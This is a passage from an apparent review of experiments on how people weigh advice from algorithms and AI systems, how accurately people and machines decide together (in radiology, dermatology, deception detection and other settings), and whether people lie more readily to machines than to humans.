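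Making people choose between their own forecast and a model's can also make a mild preference look like outright rejection. Someone who would give the model's advice a weight of 0.4 might choose their own forecast every time. An all-or-nothing choice may even discourage people from using the model, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

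The two experiments resemble different kinds of real work, depending on how often operators see outcomes. A doctor who has used an aid for years has probably seen it fail many times, like the participants who watched the model. An official making forecasts that take ten years to check may never see the aid fail, and is in a similar position to Logg and colleagues' participants.

### Later tests and null results

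More recent experiments have not found a consistent dislike of machines. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which people judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants believed human economists had written the answers, and others believed AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers they thought were human, on either factual questions or matters of opinion.

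Antoniou separates two possible sources of aversion to algorithms. People may believe that algorithms are less capable than people, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm even when it is just as capable. Good information about accuracy should correct the belief but not the dislike. The two could also offset each other if people thought chatbots were more capable but disliked choosing them, though Antoniou found no sign of this. However, marking an answer as correct is a much smaller commitment than acting on it.

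Experiments that pay participants for good decisions also give mixed results. Antoniou describes a 2023 experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people choosing between a human and an algorithm to manage investments had no strong preference and looked mainly at the returns. In a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, people were more willing to rely on an algorithm when given information about its performance, but they still used it too little.

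People may also fail to follow good advice because they can't see how to use it. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri re-examined an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which 1,011 people managed a virtual restaurant kitchen after losing their best cook. One tip, generated by an algorithm from earlier games, was that the server, a slow cook, should cook two of the four orders. Another, the tip earlier players suggested most often, was that the server should cook once. Between 24% and 48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, while 83% to 88% followed the human one. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else.

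The two tips gave different advice, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence of aversion to the algorithm as a source. Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. Many found the tip counterintuitive, and some tried it, did worse and stopped following it. Others could not fit it into their plan or lost track of how often the server had cooked. One thought "cooking" might include chopping. Such problems would probably arise with a human adviser too.

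### Blatant mistakes and unhuman ones

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) defines a mistake as blatant if even people with little expertise can confidently recognize it. In four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot, both with a model that estimated quantities and with a language model that solved reasoning problems. When the researchers repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, blatant mistakes seemed to account for part of the effect.

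Participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same mistake. This counts against the idea that people hold machines to a stricter standard. People could apply the same standard to both and still trust machines less if machines make more mistakes that look absurd to a human.

The loss of trust is sensible if the mistake is a sign of other errors. If a hospital aid rates a healthy 20-year-old as close to death, any doctor can catch the error, so it should do little harm to system accuracy. Doctors would do more harm if they then ignored the aid's sound advice about other patients. But if the error came from a fault such as mixed-up patient records, there are probably other errors that nobody can see, and doctors would be right to become more cautious.

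In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested how people respond to machine errors that few humans would make. To find out which cases people find hard, they first asked about 300 people to judge 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second one. They then built decision aids that were equally accurate but wrong about different cases. One type erred on the cases most people get wrong, another on the cases people find easy, and a third at random.

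The experiments involved 901 people. In the main one, participants answered 25 cases with feedback on their own accuracy and the aid's, then another 25 without feedback, gaining 10 cents for each correct answer and losing 10 cents for each wrong one. They rated the aids with human-like errors as more useful, more accurate and more predictable. When an aid disagreed with them, they were also more likely to change their answer if its errors were human-like.

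Arithmetic explains this better than a bias in favour of familiar mistakes does. Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the aid is right in 80. If the aid's 20 errors all fall among the person's 30, the two disagree in only 10 cases, and the aid is right in all of them. If the aid instead errs only where the person is right, they disagree in 50 cases, and the aid is right in 30 of them. A participant who had learned this from the feedback should defer more readily to the aid with human-like errors.

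The aid with unhuman errors could still help more. In this example, a person who knew when to accept its advice would get all 100 cases right, but could get at most 80 right with the other aid. In the experiments, aids with unhuman errors disagreed with people more often and so changed more answers overall. They also improved accuracy slightly more, but people fell much further short of making the best possible use of them.

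### Stakes that exist only on paper

In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) suspected that people avoid good algorithms more when the stakes are high, which is when avoiding them does more harm. Their participants played a business owner who could offer a service through an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or a human expert with a 60% chance. Some participants decided about self-driving cars, brain scans or criminal case files, and others about dating, recipes or weather forecasts. Participants avoided the algorithm more often in the serious settings, although everyone received the same €4 if the service succeeded.

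However, driving a car and choosing a recipe differ in more than the harm they could cause. Participants might have thought the serious tasks were more complex, or had different experiences of machines in each field. To separate the stakes from the setting, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, used a single business decision and changed only the description of its consequences. Participants had to choose between following an experienced management consultant, who was right in 60 of 100 such cases, and a specialized computer program, which was right in 70. One version said the decision would barely change the company's profits, while the other said a failure would be dramatic and could even threaten the company's existence.

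The researchers tested 150 students in a German university laboratory, 75 with each version. The table shows how many chose the expert. The figures for students outside the business faculty are the total minus the business students.

| Students | Chose the expert, mild consequences | Chose the expert, grave consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Business faculty | 6 of 52 (12%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Other faculties | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
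| All | 13 of 75 (17%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |

Most students chose the program in both versions. For the whole sample, the difference between the versions has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference comes entirely from the business students, among whom it is much clearer (p = 0.008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students were more familiar with this kind of decision. Among the other students the difference is reversed, but those groups are too small for this to mean much. The experiment would need to be repeated with a larger sample before anyone could rely on the result.

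Students earned €1 for a successful decision and nothing for a failure, whichever version they read. Choosing the expert therefore cost them 10 cents on average, and the threat to the company was fictional. Filiz and colleagues explain that they kept the payment the same because each student saw only one version and so would not notice a difference in pay. But a student offered €50 would surely notice that more was at stake than with €1, even without seeing the other offer. The experiment shows how people respond to a description of high stakes. They may behave differently when they stand to lose something themselves.

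Higher stakes do not make the expert a better choice here, because the only possible outcomes are success and failure. If failure would cost the company €100 million, choosing the expert, whose risk of failure is 10 percentage points higher, would cost it another €10 million on average. The experiment did not include a question about the students' reasons. Some may have doubted that the program's average success rate applied to such an unusual decision. Others may have imagined explaining a disaster to their boss and found it easier to say that they had followed a respected consultant.

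### Moral decisions

Self-driving cars and criminal case files involve moral questions as well as high stakes. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Canadians recruited online to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make certain decisions. Each participant rated either the human or the machine, not both.

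| Decision | People who completed the study | Rating for the human | Rating for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and drone scenarios, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so participants were not just predicting that the machine would decide differently. Further studies found the same aversion when the outcome was good. Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the view that machines lack a full mind. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as thinking and planning, and 1.20 for the ability to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap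 in acceptability, but this does not prove that the perceptions they measured caused it.

In the surgery and drone scenarios, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty of it. This probably lowered the machine's ratings, but the gap was even larger in the parole study, which included no such statement.

The four decisions in the table also leave the machine in sole charge, whereas a decision aid only advises. When Bigman and Gray limited the machine to an advisory role, the aversion decreased. Stressing its expertise also reduced the aversion, but only when the machine's advantage was especially obvious. Making the machine seem more able to feel did not reduce it.

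In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022), Dietvorst and Bartels offer a different explanation. They argue that people expect an algorithm to maximize some measurable outcome and ignore everything else, and that people think this is the wrong way to decide when morals are involved. To test whether people expect algorithms to maximize, they asked 707 people about seven decisions at a health insurer, from sending advertisements to covering prescriptions. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to decide by maximizing, with an average difference of 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

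Another 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer that was about to hand one of these decisions to an algorithm. They rated how likely they were to switch to another company, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). The average rating was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescription coverage. The more a decision touched on people's moral convictions, the more likely they were to say they would switch, especially when they thought maximizing was unacceptable.

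Dietvorst and Bartels also tried to separate the moral weight of a choice from its importance, which experiments on stakes tend to mix up. They asked 405 people whether a human or an equally accurate algorithm should make six choices between groups of people, such as who gets a shop's coupons and whom a helicopter rescues first from a flood. People with stronger moral convictions about a choice leaned more towards the human. After accounting for moral conviction and the type of choice, the researchers detected no effect of the choice's importance. Moral conviction may therefore explain part of the aversion that Filiz, Judek and colleagues found in their serious settings.

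The strongest test of the explanation made a human behave as people expect an algorithm to. In this experiment, 1,605 people read that the insurer had given prescription decisions to either a new employee or an algorithm. Some also read that the company would train the employee or algorithm to maximize measurable outcomes. The table shows how much participants who passed a comprehension check wanted to switch insurers, on average.

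| Who decides on prescriptions | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximize made people considerably more inclined to leave. The same training made less difference for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected it to maximize. But even when both were trained the same way, the algorithm scored 0.42 points worse. This is about half of the original gap of 0.81, so the dislike of maximizing doesn't explain the whole gap. Participants may have believed that a trained employee would still bend the rules for a desperate patient.

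### Errors or disagreements about goals

In the 2026 experiment by Filiz and colleagues, the text defined success and gave both success rates, and students were paid only for success. By that standard, choosing the consultant was a mistake unless a student had a reason to distrust those figures.

The moral refusals aren't algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because preferring the human didn't mean giving up accuracy. Bigman and Gray did not tell participants in these four studies that the machine was more accurate, and Dietvorst and Bartels told theirs that the human and the algorithm deciding between groups were equally accurate. A person may think that no machine should decide on parole, even one that never makes a wrong prediction, because they want somebody to listen to the victims and take responsibility for the decision.

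People can still object to an algorithm's goals because of a factual mistake. The imagined customers assumed that an employee would be less single-minded than an algorithm, which may be false if the insurer pays its staff to keep costs down. Customers who switch to a company with human reviewers could then be no better off. People can also blame an algorithm for a choice that humans made, such as OPTN's decision to rank liver patients by urgency.

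Researchers can test whether people object to a machine aid's errors or to its goal by improving its accuracy and changing its goal separately. People worried about errors should respond when only the accuracy improves, and people who object to the goal should respond when only the goal changes. The experiment on training an employee to maximize comes close to changing only the goal. Few studies test both changes with the same people.

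### From lay participants to professionals

These experiments are useful for finding out what causes people to follow or reject advice. Researchers can give two randomly assigned groups the same advice under different labels and attribute the difference in their responses to the label. Researchers also know the right answers, which courts and hospitals often do not. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how often doctors or judges reject good advice at work.

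Logg and colleagues compared 301 online lay participants with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probabilities of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the EU by July 2017. The lay participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from people. The professionals gave little weight to either. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the lay participants' when the advice was labeled as human, and less accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic.

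This is some evidence that experience makes people less willing to take advice, but it doesn't show that professionals distrust machines in particular. The accuracy result rests on only three events. For one of them, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, the advised probability was just 12% but the event happened, so following the advice would have been a mistake. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay group.

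Professionals have more to lose from an aid than students do. In the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people who risk being replaced by an algorithm. A radiologist could be more hostile to an aid than a student who earns a few dollars in the laboratory. But the radiologist may also have used the aid on thousands of scans and know how it tends to perform, while participants in the admissions task saw at most 15 forecasts before deciding.

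People also have fewer options in the laboratory. A participant who distrusts the model can usually only ignore it or give it less weight. None of the experiments described here allowed participants to change the facts the model received, or to toss a coin instead of choosing between the two forecasts.

The most important difference is probably that participants in the admissions and airline tasks had no private information, because they worked from the same facts as the model. A doctor with information that the aid lacks might reject its advice just as often as these participants did and get much better results.

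## Experiments comparing the machine alone with people who use it

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with advice from an AI system. The system alone was right 73% of the time, so giving people the final say made the decisions 4 percentage points less accurate than leaving them to the system.

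To tell whether combining a person with a machine is worthwhile, researchers need to measure the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Many experiments leave out the machine alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that when the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair can easily beat the unaided person, because the person only has to copy the machine's answers. It is then unclear why the person is needed. A hospital may still keep a doctor in charge because the law requires it or because patients want somebody to answer for the decision. In that case, comparing the pair with the machine alone shows how much accuracy the hospital gives up.

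### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 106, which yielded 370 comparisons, and pooled them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so a typical person with AI did about as well as someone at the 74th percentile without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

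| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than machine | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger than person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the results for creative tasks and for choices is clear. Granting parole or a loan is a choice among set options, so the less favourable figure for choices applies here.

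How well people did the task compared with the machine made a bigger difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In a bird identification task with the same design as the hotel review task, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. The explanation is plausible, but the bird and hotel tasks differ in more than people's skill. It is also discouraging for decision aids, because formulas usually predict at least as well as the experts who use them.

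Results varied very widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The average may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence agrees with the original average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People using AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed the second comparison. Without 8 outliers among those 54, the shortfall was smaller (g = −0.20) but still clear. The agents may have made mistakes in reading the papers, and the researchers checked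 only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it probably also lags behind the newest models.

Much less data can be pooled for doctors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, but could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Their combined estimate was compatible with anything from a large loss of accuracy to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors using AI did not always beat it.

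People and machines can complement each other well when a formula combines their answers. The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both humans and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different errors that cancelled out. Unlike the humans in these groups, a doctor using a machine's advice has to decide whether the machine is right, and most experiments find that accuracy is lost at that step.

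### Two errors and two yardsticks

An operator can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Only rejecting correct advice can make the operator and machine together less accurate than the machine alone, because an operator who accepts wrong advice only repeats the machine's mistake. Compared with the operator alone, accuracy can fall only when the operator gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, since an operator who rejects advice keeps their own answer.

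A study that compares assisted doctors only with unassisted ones therefore tends to make over-reliance look like the main danger. A fairer comparison is with the score a doctor and machine would get together if they were right whenever either one was right. Doctors fall short of that score when they give up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one, and also when they reject its correct advice and stay wrong.

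### Judges who could overrule a lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) found in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* that people's overrides eliminated a machine's entire advantage. The researchers asked people online to describe their most important activity of the coming week. Some told the truth, while others presented a stranger's plan as their own. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the 1,640 usable statements to tell true from false by the kinds of words people used.

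They then gave 325 of the remaining statements to 586 paid participants, who acted as judges and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The judges moved a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group had no advice. For a second group, the slider started at the classifier's estimate, and the judges could move it anywhere. The third group's slider also started there, but they could move it by at most 10 points. About three judges in each group rated each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

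| Who decides | Accuracy | Lies caught | True statements recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without advice | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Judges free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

Judges who were free to overrule the classifier did no better than chance. Their verdicts matched the classifier's on 47% of statements, the same share as for judges who never saw its estimates.

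The judges lost the classifier's accuracy because their overrides were unrelated to its errors. Of the study's 310 statements, the classifier was right about 215, and the judges reversed 114 of those verdicts. It was wrong about the other 95, and they reversed 51. The classifier was therefore right in 69% of the cases they overrode, the same as its overall accuracy. Of the judges' 158 mistakes, 114 came from rejecting a correct verdict and 44 from accepting a wrong one.

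Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute these overrides mainly to truth bias, people's tendency to assume that others are honest. The judges without advice also called most statements true, so those who overrode the classifier may have done so because they believed the speaker, not because they distrusted the machine.

The 10-point limit protected accuracy mainly by preventing overrides. Judges could reverse the classifier only when its estimate was close to the dividing line. They did so for 51 of 321 statements, correcting 23 errors and introducing 28.

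Some organizations send only a machine's uncertain cases to human reviewers, but the results give little support for doing so here. On the 180 statements where the classifier's estimate was within 10 points of even odds, the classifier was right 62% of the time, judges with the 10-point limit 59%, judges free to overrule it 55%, and judges without advice 53%. On the 27 closest calls, judges free to overrule the classifier were right 60% of the time and the classifier 50%, but with so few statements the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%.

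When a machine is uncertain, it makes sense to ask a person only if that person knows something useful about the case. These judges had a short text about a stranger's plans, and many of the lies described someone else's real plans. A border officer who can ask follow-up questions may do better.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Unlike those judges, radiologists are experts and often have private information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. Because many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled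 opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

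For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds that it is present, from 1:9 to 1:3. A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate a 25% chance. If the AI also reports 25% because of the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay the same. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence will triple the odds again and arrive at 50%, which could lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

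Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit of using it, not make a radiologist do worse than without it. Counting the shared evidence twice, however, can push an estimate in the wrong direction and turn a correct decision into a mistake. The radiologists gave probabilities, so their errors don't divide neatly into advice accepted and advice rejected, but underweighting the AI resembles rejecting correct advice, and double counting resembles accepting wrong advice.

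The researchers propose dividing the work. They calculate that for most patients it would be best to let either the AI or an unassisted radiologist decide, depending on the AI's prediction. Many more patients would benefit from a radiologist using the AI if radiologists combined the information correctly. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

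### Doctors with language models

Language models were soon strong enough to raise the same problem in diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors diagnosed better with AI as either a first or a second opinion, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

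These overall scores don't separate the two kinds of error. But doctors in the 2024 trial must have missed many of the model's good answers, either by rejecting them or by asking questions that didn't elicit them. Accepting wrong advice can't explain why they gained so little from a model that performed well.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from a language model with passages from medical sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 cases.

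| First answer and model's advice | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The doctors would have scored 94% if they had been right whenever either their first answer or the model's advice was right. They fell short of that by 84 cases. In 67 of these avoidable errors (about 80%), they went against correct advice, including 6 in which they abandoned a correct answer that the model had also given. In the other 17, they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice.

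When the doctors and the model disagreed and one of them was right, the doctors rejected 36% of the correct advice and accepted 35% of the wrong advice, so they were not especially stubborn. Rejecting correct advice caused more errors than accepting wrong advice because the model was usually right. With a better model, rejection would tend to cause an even larger share of these errors. Chanda and colleagues chose an open-weight model, Llama-4 Scout, that a clinic could run on its own computers. With GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, the same system answered 93% of the benchmark questions correctly.

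Doctors were more likely to change their answer when a passage from a medical source seemed to support the model, whether the model was right or wrong. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases with at least one such passage and 34% of cases without one. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the original answer in 35% of cases with such a passage and 92% of cases without one. The 35% figure is based on only 23 cases. The researchers did not assign good and bad passages at random, so a persuasive case may have produced both the apparent support and the change of mind. Some of the overall improvement could have come from answering each question twice.

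A 2026 trial with pathologists shows that counting how often people agree with wrong AI predictions can exaggerate over-reliance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* classes 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (9.1%) as corrections of a wrong unassisted diagnosis. In a group of 120 readings where the AI's displayed prediction was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 changed from right to wrong.

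### Why one session may mislead

Most of these experiments test people who are new to the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn where the machine was strong.

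Combinations of person and machine did somewhat better, relative to the better of the two alone, in studies that gave feedback (g = 0.12) than in those that didn't (g = −0.17), though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger among studies where the machine explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may mainly help people who can check whether the machine's reasoning tends to lead to right answers. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

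Operators at work often see only some of the outcomes, so an experiment without feedback may still be more realistic than one with it, even if it lasts only half an hour.

People can get better or worse at working with an aid the longer they use it. They may learn when it tends to be wrong, stop checking it, or tire of its alerts and ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to explain with invented figures for doctors' accuracy.

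| Doctor's past year | With the aid today | Without the aid today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the aid | 81% | 75% |
| Used it for every patient | 78% | 71% |

The immediate effect is the 6-point gain on first use, from 75% to 81%. The habituation effect is the change in assisted decisions after a year of use, here a loss of 3 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 3 points over never having the aid. The skilling effect compares the two groups when neither has the aid. It is −4 points, so the regular users have lost some of their own skill.

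A one-day experiment with new users would measure the gain of 6 points but not the effects of longer use. A year-long trial would not necessarily solve this problem. Many trials randomly choose the patients for whom a doctor sees the aid's output, so the same doctor makes both the assisted and the unassisted decisions. If doctors see it for half their patients, and half the exposure has half the effect, they will score 79.5% with the aid and 73% without it. The trial will show a gain of 6.5 points, more than twice the true benefit of 3, partly because the aid has made the unassisted decisions worse.

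Assigning each doctor to have the aid always or never gives the correct global effect but cannot show how it came about. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend adding doctors who start using the aid at different times and others who stop at different times. A year-long trial with monthly steps would need at least 24 doctors, one for each pattern, and far more for precise results. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the order of tasks affected radiologists' accuracy and found no sign that it did, but even the radiologists who took part longest made only 240 readings, half of them with the AI. Records of overrides in working hospitals can cover far more decisions, though usually without random assignment.

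## Experiments on lying to machines

Participants in the advice experiments could ignore the machine but could not give it false information. Other researchers have let people lie by paying them according to what they report about a private event, such as a coin toss. These experiments show what makes it easier to lie to a machine.

### Measuring lies that nobody can see

In a typical experiment, each participant tosses a coin ten times in private and earns money for every toss they report as a win. Nobody can tell whether a person who reports eight wins was lucky or lying. But luck evens out across a large group, so researchers compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

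Suppose 100 people report 620 wins in 1,000 tosses. A fair coin should give about 500, and honest reports would exceed 550 less than once in a thousand such experiments. If nobody reports a win as a loss, the 120 extra wins must come from the roughly 500 losing tosses, so people misreported about 24% of their losses. In general, if p is the share of tosses reported as wins and m is the share of losing tosses misreported, then

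m = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.62, this gives 0.24 as the share of losing tosses reported as wins, but the number of people who lied is still unknown. Out of 100 people, 24 could have reported every loss as a win while the other 76 were honest, or all 100 could have lied about roughly a quarter of their losses. The spread of the reports helps to distinguish these cases. In the first, about 24 people would report ten wins out of ten, while in the second probably only one would. Die rolls work in much the same way, because honest reports should average 3.5.

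### Reporting to a person or a machine

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, for 2 Swiss francs (about $2) per winning toss. Some reported their results to an experimenter by voice call or text chat. Others used an online form or an automated voice system that played recordings of the experimenters. The experimenters knew every participant's name but told participants that nobody would ask questions about their results.

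| Reported to | Participants | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by voice | 152 | 54% | 8% |
| Person, by text chat | 86 | 56% | 12% |
| Automated voice system | 69 | 60% | 20% |
| Online form | 161 | 62% | 23% |

When a person received the report, it made little difference whether people spoke or typed, and they were not noticeably more honest with the recorded voice than with the form. The paper's headline finding, that people cheat about three times as much with a machine, comes from comparing the form with the voice call with a person. Pooling the two channels of each kind gives 9% for reports to a person and 22% for reports to a machine. The University of Michigan School of Information reports these figures as shares of people in its summary of the work, but the formula gives shares of losing tosses.

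People also told bolder lies to machines. By chance alone, 5.5% of participants would get eight or more wins. That many were claimed by 8% of those reporting to a person and 21% of those reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups and more common than expected by chance.

In a second experiment, 380 new students reported ten tosses through an online form, then tossed ten more times and chose whether to report these by form or by voice call. About half chose each. Each extra win claimed in the first round made a student about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form, so a student who claimed nine wins was about 15 points more likely to choose it than one who claimed five. The true difference between cheaters and honest students is probably larger, because some of the high scorers were honest and lucky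 and had no reason to avoid the call.

However, choosing the call did not prove that a student was honest. The researchers invited only some students to report their second set of tosses, and 88 did so. Those who had chosen the call claimed wins in 60% of tosses, compared with 66% among those who had chosen the form.

The machines in Zurich were simple even for 2013 and 2014, when the first experiment took place. Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, compared people with chatbots and also found more honesty towards people, at least when the other party showed signs of being able to act independently. But participants in their experiment were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a person. This conflicts with the Zurich result, and it is unclear why the two differ.

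### Auditors with known and hidden rules

The students in Zurich ran no risk of punishment, but a hospital or bank may check its records. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added a check to a similar task. At Paderborn University, 170 students each drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and privately reported the number by computer. One randomly chosen student per session received €15 for each point reported, unless the check led to a penalty.

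The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards were twos. The researchers counted the cards left after each session and found that nobody had drawn anything higher than a two. Every report above 2 was therefore a lie, and the researchers could detect lying without comparing the group's reports with those expected by chance.

A higher report was more likely to trigger a check, and a bigger lie was more likely to bring a penalty if a check exposed it. For someone who had drawn a 2, each extra point claimed raised the overall risk of a penalty by 10 percentage points. The penalty cut the payment to €15. A winner who honestly reported the 2 received €30. A winner who claimed a 4 had an 80% chance of €60 and a 20% chance of €15, or €51 on average. The average rose to €57 for claiming a 5 and €60 for claiming a 6, the biggest lie.

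In some sessions the experimenter carried out the check by drawing numbered balls, and in others a computer algorithm did. Some students knew the rules, while others knew only that a human or an algorithm would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payment. The rules were always the same.

| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Students | Honest | Lied, but claimed less than 6 | Claimed 6 |
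|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Algorithm, known rules | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, hidden rules | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Algorithm, hidden rules | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, who did the checking made almost no difference. The share who lied ranged from 40% to 58% across the four groups, but chance could explain these differences.

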